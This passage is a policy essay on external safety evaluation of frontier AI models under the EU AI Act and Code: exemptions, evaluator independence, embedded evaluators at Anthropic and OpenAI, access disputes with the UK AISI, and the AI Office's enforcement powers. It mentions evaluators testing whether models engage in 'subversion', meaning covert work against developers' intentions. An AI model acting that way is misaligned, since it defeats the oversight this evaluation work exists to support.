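A provider may proceed without external evaluators in two cases. The first is when its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The second is when it started looking for evaluators early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, but couldn't appoint anyone qualified. In the second case, it must account for the additional uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

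The exemption for a failed search has a practical reason. *The EU's Real AI Leverage* (Christoph, 2026) describes the pool of qualified evaluators as small and calls for an accreditation process that a new evaluator could complete within six months. But the exemption also weakens the provider's incentive to offer good terms. If a provider offers three days of access, low pay and no right to publish, good evaluators may not apply. The AI Office should therefore ask what the provider offered as well as how long it searched.

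Even when neither exemption applies, the Code lets the provider, not the external evaluators, decide whether the testing was sufficient. Apollo could warn OpenAI that its short time with Astra weakened its results, but it couldn't postpone the release.

The AI Office is developing a system for scoring external evaluators on their qualifications and independence. It presented a proposal to experts from 19 organisations at a workshop on 15 July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. The experts suggested clarifications, including on how to score financial and management independence. The AI Office responded in a report published on 21 October, but its views could still change. The workshop covered evaluators that providers engage. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) excluded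 the requirements for experts whom the Commission appoints for its own evaluations.

A score could help a provider show that it had chosen a competent evaluator, but it would not show that the evaluator had enough time, since even the best team may learn little in three days.

Independence is probably harder to score than skill. The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, has published a standard called AEF-1 that sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations, including independence, access and transparency. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that AEF-1's conflict-of-interest rules have large gaps. The employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. AEF-1 also allows an evaluator's donors to hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies, and it can't prevent a provider from using future access as leverage.

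Rules could deal with most of these problems, for instance by requiring disclosure or a waiting period before an evaluator may join the company. It is harder to remove the pressure on an evaluator that depends on the provider for future access, and so has a reason to stop testing when the provider wants it to. Several providers could instead pay into a common fund, and the AI Office or another body could assign the evaluators. Providers would still have a legitimate reason to reject an evaluator with poor security.

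### How far access depends on the provider

Providers take part in tests by the UK's AISI voluntarily, so AISI cannot insist on access to a model. On 1 September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved partners without first giving it to AISI. This was the first time that AISI had been unable to test an Anthropic model before release, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* quotes Anthropic as saying that the model was available only to a set of US organisations.

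On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a provider with access similar to an employee's. Within two weeks, Anthropic had refused one outside tester and promised others much deeper access than before. Both decisions may have been reasonable, but no rule required Anthropic to explain the refusal to AISI or to make the promise.

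The provider's government can also control access. Later in September, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until US authorities had tested them, according to a *Politico* report cited in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg (Business Standard, *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*). A US official told *Politico* that this had been the policy for every new frontier model, which is hard to reconcile with AISI's access to Astra before its release. In October, the *Telegraph* reported that the US government had reversed the request (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026).

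Embedded evaluators may be able to judge the sufficiency of testing better than outsiders who receive a model for a few days. They can watch training, speak to staff and see which tests the provider considered but didn't run. But they still depend on terms they negotiate with the provider. Anthropic is developing three levels of access, which NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes:

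| Level | Access | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What a narrow investigation needs | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| 2 | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic may redact and the evaluator may publicly challenge the redactions |
| 3 | Similar to an employee's | Similar to level 2 |

SecureBio is at the first level and METR at the third. Six METR employees have Anthropic hardware and office space, and can use internal systems much as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams do. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions.

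In November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to leave confidential evidence out of its reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how an omission affects its conclusions. Apollo can't publish information it learns only from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently.

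Apollo will assess four claims, including that "strong evaluations and red teaming do not elicit subversion", where subversion means covert work against the developers' intentions. To accept this claim, Apollo must decide which evaluations are strong enough. Its reports will name the questions it couldn't assess, so readers can see some of the limits of its evidence.

The AI Office plans a workshop on embedded evaluation in January 2027. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on 27 November, asks how long access should last, on what grounds a provider may redact a report, and whether a regulator such as the AI Office should grade the evaluators. It also asks how an evaluator can widen the scope of an assessment that has already begun, and how to resolve disputes about this. Answers to these last two questions could help an evaluator that finds a warning sign in the last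 week of an assessment and needs another month to investigate.

### The AI Office

The AI Office doesn't depend on a provider's consent in the way AISI does. According to a law firm's summary on the legal site Mondaq, it first used its formal powers on 29 August 2026, less than four weeks after they took effect, when it sent legally binding requests for information to providers of general-purpose models. One set of requests covered safety, security, independent external evaluations and monitoring after release. The Commission has not named the recipients, but its executive vice-president Henna Virkkunen reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. The other set, on training data and copyright, went to more than 30 companies.

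These requests rest on Article 91 of the AI Act, which lets the Commission demand documents and any further information it needs to establish whether a provider complies. The Commission could ask when a provider fixed its sample size, how many hours its testers worked, or whether an evaluator asked for more time. A provider that ignores a request or gives misleading answers risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover.

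If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92 or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also investigate systemic risks after an alert from the Scientific Panel. The Brussels Times' *EU launches expert bodies to guide AI Act enforcement* reports that the panel has 60 members and that its work includes evaluation methods. To evaluate a model, the AI Office can request access to it through a programming interface or other technical means, including the source code. Like the provider, its staff must then decide when to end a search that has found nothing.

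Article 93, as adopted in 2024, allows the Commission to request mitigation measures if its own evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk. The Commission can also request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. However, the provision on bringing a provider into compliance refers to Articles 53 and 54, which cover matters such as documentation and copyright, and not to Article 55. It is therefore doubtful whether the Commission could use Article 93 to order another month of testing. It could still fine a provider for infringing Article 55, and the threat of a fine might have the same effect.

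The AI Office has the best claim to decide how much risk the public should bear, because it represents people who could suffer the harm and gains nothing from a release. But it may demand too much testing, because people are more likely to blame a regulator for a disaster it missed than for a useful model it delayed. It also knows less about a new model than the provider does, and the Code doesn't require the Office's approval before release.

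A code could therefore divide the judgement. For each kind of harm, the AI Office would set the confidence required before a provider may claim that its model is below a limit. The provider would design the tests and remain responsible for the release. An external evaluator would state whether the evidence supports the claim at that level of confidence, and whether it had enough time and access to tell. A provider that released the model despite a negative answer would have to explain why to the AI Office. This would take the choice of required confidence away from the provider, which benefits most from a low requirement, though the evaluator would still make value judgements, such as how to grade a borderline answer.

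Under the present rules, the AI Office mostly judges whether testing was sufficient after the provider has made its decision. A fine for inadequate evaluation would give other providers an example of what is not enough. The provider could challenge the fine before the Court of Justice, which has full power to review fines under the Act and could cancel, reduce or increase them.
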